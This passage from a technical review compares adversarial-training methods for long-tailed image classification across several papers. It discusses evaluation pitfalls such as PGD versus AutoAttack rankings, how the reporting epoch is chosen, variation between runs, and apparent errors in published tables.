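| AT-BSL | 35.27% | 33.47% | 31.78% | 3.49 |

RoBal ranks first under PGD but third under AutoAttack. Because the ranking changes, subtracting a fixed amount from every PGD score would not correct for the difference. A lead that appears only under PGD is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness, especially if one of the methods changes the final layer.

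### Balanced robustness

Wang and colleagues, who proposed TAET, argue that earlier work on long-tailed robustness overlooked an important measure, balanced robustness. It averages the robust accuracies a_c of the C classes, while ordinary robust accuracy weights each class by its number of test images, N_c:

```
ordinary robust accuracy  =  Σ_c (N_c / N) · a_c
balanced robustness       =  (1 / C) · Σ_c a_c
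```

If every class has the same number of test images, N_c/N equals 1/C and the two measures are identical. This is true of the standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, so balanced robustness on them is the same figure that earlier papers reported.

Wang and colleagues also describe balanced accuracy as combining true positive and true negative rates. Averaging both rates over all classes would give a different number. On a balanced test set with overall accuracy a, it would be

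```
½ · [ a + 1 − (1 − a)/(C − 1) ]
```

With ten classes and 30% accuracy, this comes to 61%. TAET's published scores of 20% to 30% fit the simple average better. On a balanced test set, both versions rise with ordinary accuracy, so they rank methods in the same order as it does.

The ranking of methods can change when the test set is itself long-tailed. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, standard adversarial training scored 26.28% under PGD on balanced test images, and balanced softmax scored 31.98%. The reported tail averages imply that the two methods averaged 78.6% and 68.9%, respectively, on the two largest classes. If the test images had the same class proportions as the training set, standard adversarial training would score about 52% and balanced softmax about 50%. Like Zhao and colleagues' test set, the robust risk that Zhang and colleagues target with RobustLT gives each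 class an equal share.

### One class or a tail group

The 2025 figures in this table come from Cho and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from Zhao and colleagues. Cho and colleagues treat the smallest class, trucks, as the tail of CIFAR-10-LT, while Zhao and colleagues use the eight smallest classes. Both measure tail robustness with PGD, not AutoAttack.

| Method | Smallest class, 2025 | All classes, 2025 | Eight smallest, 2026 | All classes, 2026 |
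|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.0% | 29.30% | 13.19% | 26.28% |
| Balanced softmax | 22.0% | 35.87% | 22.75% | 31.98% |
| RoBal | 33.1% | 35.33% | 26.71% | 33.47% |

RoBal leads balanced softmax (AT-BSL) by 11.1 points on trucks, the smallest class, but by only 4.0 on the eight smallest classes. A method can score well on a single class by over-correcting for class frequency. For example, a network that labelled every image a truck would score 100% on trucks but 10% overall. RoBal uses a stronger frequency correction than AT-BSL, which may explain part of its lead on trucks.

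The figure for one class is also based on only 1,000 test images. At 35% accuracy, the choice of images alone gives it a standard error of 1.5 points, which is substantial compared with the 3.8-point gap between RoBal and the network that Cho and colleagues trained with a balanced teacher.

A group of eight classes is harder to manipulate, but it mixes rarity with difficulty because it includes birds, cats and deer. Neither measure separately reports the accuracy of the weakest class, which an attacker who can choose the class would target. Yue and colleagues found that cats remained the least robust class even though several classes had far fewer training images. Publishing the accuracy of each of the ten classes would avoid the problem.

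### The same methods in two papers

Yue and colleagues (2024) and Cho and colleagues (2025) both tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | 2024, best epoch | 2025, best epoch | 2024, last epoch | 2025, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 25.76% | 27.57% | 24.23% | 25.81% |
| TRADES | 26.41% | 27.01% | 25.78% | 26.45% |
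| MART | 27.73% | 27.59% | 27.30% | 26.55% |
| AWP | 29.53% | 30.35% | 29.12% | 30.35% |
| RoBal | 29.54% | 28.83% | 25.63% | 25.00% |
| REAT | 32.20% | 32.45% | 28.61% | 26.68% |
| AT-BSL | 31.78% | 32.27% | 26.97% | 27.46% |
| AT-BSL with RandAugment | 34.24% | – | 33.44% | – |
| Balanced teacher | – | 34.32% | – | 33.74% |

For the seven methods that both papers tested, the best-epoch figures differ by 0.7 points on average and by up to 1.8. The last-epoch figures differ by 1.0 on average and by up to 1.9. A difference of about a point between figures from different papers therefore cannot establish a gain. For example, the 0.08 points between RandAugment and the balanced teacher are no reason to prefer either method. It is better to compare each method's gain over AT-BSL in the same paper, and these gains are also close, at 2.46 and 2.05 points.

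Training settings may differ even within one paper. In the main comparison by Yue and colleagues, RoBal used its original settings (80 epochs, batches of 64 and five attack steps), while AT-BSL used 100 epochs, batches of 128 and ten steps. When they retrained RoBal with the AT-BSL settings, its accuracy rose from 29.54% to 31.26%. When they retrained REAT for 100 epochs, its accuracy fell from 32.20% to 31.77%. With these retrained results, RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL are within 0.52 points of each other, and most of RoBal's apparent weakness on this task is gone.

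TAET's result does not belong in the table, although Wang and colleagues used the same type of network and imbalance ratio. They report 19.79% for AT-BSL at the last epoch, compared with about 27% in the other two papers. Averaging over classes cannot explain the gap, because on a balanced test set it gives the same figure as overall accuracy. Something else in training or testing must differ, so TAET's 25.30% is meaningful only relative to its own baseline. The main AutoAttack results for the 2026 methods, RobustLT and CGRm, use a WideResNet-28-10, so they do not belong in the table either.

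Figures for the larger WideResNet-34-10 vary as well. On CIFAR-10-LT, Wu and colleagues report 28.15% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training. Yue and colleagues report 27.66% with RoBal's settings. With their own settings, they report 27.07% at the best epoch and 24.94% at the last. Wu and colleagues also give three figures for RoBal at the same imbalance ratio. They report 31.72% for a version tuned towards clean accuracy, 32.04% for one tuned towards robust accuracy, and 32.70% in a comparison of imbalance ratios.

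Yue and colleagues' headline gain of 6.66 points over RoBal with this network is the difference between 37.15% for AT-BSL combined with AutoAugment and 30.49% for RoBal in their own tests. Without augmentation, AT-BSL scored 32.80%, so AutoAugment accounts for 4.35 of the 6.66 points. The total gain would be 4.45 points if measured against the 32.70% reported in the original RoBal paper.

### The choice of epoch

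Methods that reduce robust overfitting have a much larger lead when compared at the last epoch than at the best epoch. In the cross-paper table, the balanced teacher's lead over AT-BSL is 2.05 points at the best epoch and 6.28 at the last. RandAugment's lead grows from 2.46 to 6.47 points.

Cho and colleagues claim tail gains of 7.1 points on CIFAR-100-LT and 3.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet-LT. These figures, like their 20.3-point claim for CIFAR-10-LT, match the last-epoch results. At the best epochs, the two gains are 5.5 and 3.0 points. The last epoch is still a fair test for someone who cannot set aside images for early stopping.

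Both papers choose the best epoch by PGD accuracy. Yue and colleagues show this choice on a plot of test robustness, so their best-epoch scores are probably slightly optimistic.

Selecting the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD can also give a worse model. For REAT on CIFAR-100-LT at an IR of 50, Cho and colleagues report 13.73% under PGD at the "best" epoch and 12.28% at the last. But the last epoch has higher accuracy under AutoAttack (11.15% compared with 10.64%), on clean images (36.51% compared with 26.62%), and on clean images from the ten smallest classes (19.1% compared with 9.2%). AT-BSL shows the same pattern at this ratio. Selecting the epoch with a weaker form of AutoAttack on held-out images would be safer.

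### Repeated runs

Most figures in these comparisons have no measure of spread. Judging by the five AT-BSL runs of Yue and colleagues, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points under AutoAttack. Retrained RoBal, retrained REAT and AT-BSL differ by at most 0.52 points, which is well within that variation.

Repeating a run with the same images doesn't measure how much the results depend on which images were selected. CIFAR-10-LT keeps only 100 of the 5,000 truck photographs, and a different 100 could be easier or harder to learn from. Differences in selection could explain some of the disagreement between papers, and they should matter most for the smallest classes. The RobustLT results are averages over three random versions of the training set, so they include part of this variation.

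### Apparent errors in published tables

Several entries in the tables by Cho and colleagues look like copying or typing errors:

- In the augmentation experiments on CIFAR-100-LT, all ten figures for plain REAT repeat those for AT-BSL. The main comparison gives REAT a best-epoch tail accuracy of 11.4% under PGD instead of 12.4%. With the lower figure, AutoAugment's gain for REAT on the tail is 5.3 points instead of 4.3.
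- In the comparison of imbalance ratios, the balanced-teacher results at an IR of 10 are the same for the best and last epochs. The main comparison gives different and mostly higher best-epoch figures, including 18.73% under AutoAttack instead of 18.53%.
- At an IR of 5, the same method has 24.13% PGD accuracy at its best epoch and 25.00% at its last. This should be impossible, because they define the best epoch by PGD accuracy.
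- On CIFAR-10-LT, AWP has identical PGD and AutoAttack scores at the best and last epochs, although its clean accuracy differs.
- On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, the balanced-teacher network's clean accuracy jumps from 38.44% to 49.37% by the last epoch. No other method there changes by more than three points, so the intended figure may be 39.37%.

None of these would reverse the paper's main finding, since the balanced teacher also does best on the tail classes in the unaffected rows. But they make differences of less than a point harder to trust.

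### Tiny-ImageNet-LT

The images in Tiny-ImageNet-LT have 64 × 64 pixels, four times as many as CIFAR images. Yue et al. and Cho et al. both used a PreActResNet-18 and an imbalance ratio of 10. The results below are for the best epoch.

| Method | AutoAttack, 2024 | AutoAttack, 2025 | PGD, tail, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 11.37% | 10.98% | 5.4% |
| MART | – | 11.94% | 6.0% |
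| RoBal | 8.98% | 10.44% | 4.4% |
| REAT | – | 11.99% | 12.6% |
| AT-BSL | 11.83% | 11.85% | 13.0% |
| AT-BSL with RandAugment | 12.73% | – | – |
| Balanced teacher | – | 12.57% | 16.0% |

The two papers report similar results for AT-BSL, and in both, RoBal scores below standard adversarial training. Overall gains are much smaller than on CIFAR-10-LT, and no method beats standard adversarial training in the same paper by more than 1.6 points. MART, which doesn't correct for class frequency, matches AT-BSL on average but has less than half its tail accuracy. The benefit of balanced softmax on this dataset therefore hardly shows unless tail accuracy is reported.

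Cho and colleagues define the tail for this dataset as the 20 smallest classes, which would contain 1,000 test images at 50 per class. Accuracy on 1,000 images can vary in steps of 0.1%, but all 32 of their tail figures for this dataset are multiples of 0.2%. That would fit a group of 500 images, so the tail may be ten classes.

CGRm, the newest method, also gains less on datasets other than CIFAR-10-LT. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CGRm built on standard adversarial training beats balanced softmax by 3.33 points under attack on CIFAR-10-LT. It leads by 0.73 points on CIFAR-100-LT and trails by 0.05 points on Tiny-ImageNet-LT, though it leads by 0.42 points on the tail classes of Tiny-ImageNet-LT. These two datasets have more classes and a lower imbalance ratio than CIFAR-10-LT, so it is hard to tell which difference shrinks the gain.

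### ImageNet-LT and naturally imbalanced data

In their preliminary test of RoBal on ImageNet-LT, Wu and colleagues used full-sized photographs. To save computation, they trained a ResNet-50 with single-step attacks and with Fast adversarial training. The table gives results with and without RoBal.

| Training and budget | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, 2/255 | 25.64% → 30.02% | 14.59% → 17.67% |
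| Fast, 2/255 | 11.36% → 15.45% | 7.16% → 10.31% |
| Single-step, 4/255 | 21.94% → 25.88% | 9.45% → 11.87% |
| Fast, 4/255 | 7.20% → 10.76% | 3.76% → 6.13% |

The gains in clean accuracy are consistent, but the robustness gains of 2.4 to 3.2 points are less certain because Wu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet-LT. On CIFAR-10-LT, RoBal's lead over standard adversarial training was larger under PGD than under AutoAttack, by 0.7 points in Wu and colleagues' tests and by 4.9 points in Yue and colleagues' tests. An overstatement of 4.9 points would be larger than the entire robustness gain on ImageNet-LT.

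ImageNet-LT is also artificially thinned. The skin-lesion dataset DermaMNIST is naturally imbalanced, but TAET led AT-BSL there by only 0.70 points under AutoAttack. Given the dataset's size and imbalance ratio, its smallest class can have at most 170 images. If a fifth of them are in the test set, each changes the seven-class average by at least 0.4 points, so two images could account for the entire lead.

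All of these robust accuracies were measured with attacks, so they are upper limits that a better attack could lower. A certified method would prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a prediction, and the methods may rank differently on certified accuracy. The results also may not carry over to pretrained networks. Cho and colleagues start both the teacher and the student from random weights, so everything the networks learn about trucks comes from 100 photographs. Pretraining on other images could ease that shortage, and the gains from a balanced teacher or augmentation might then be quite different.
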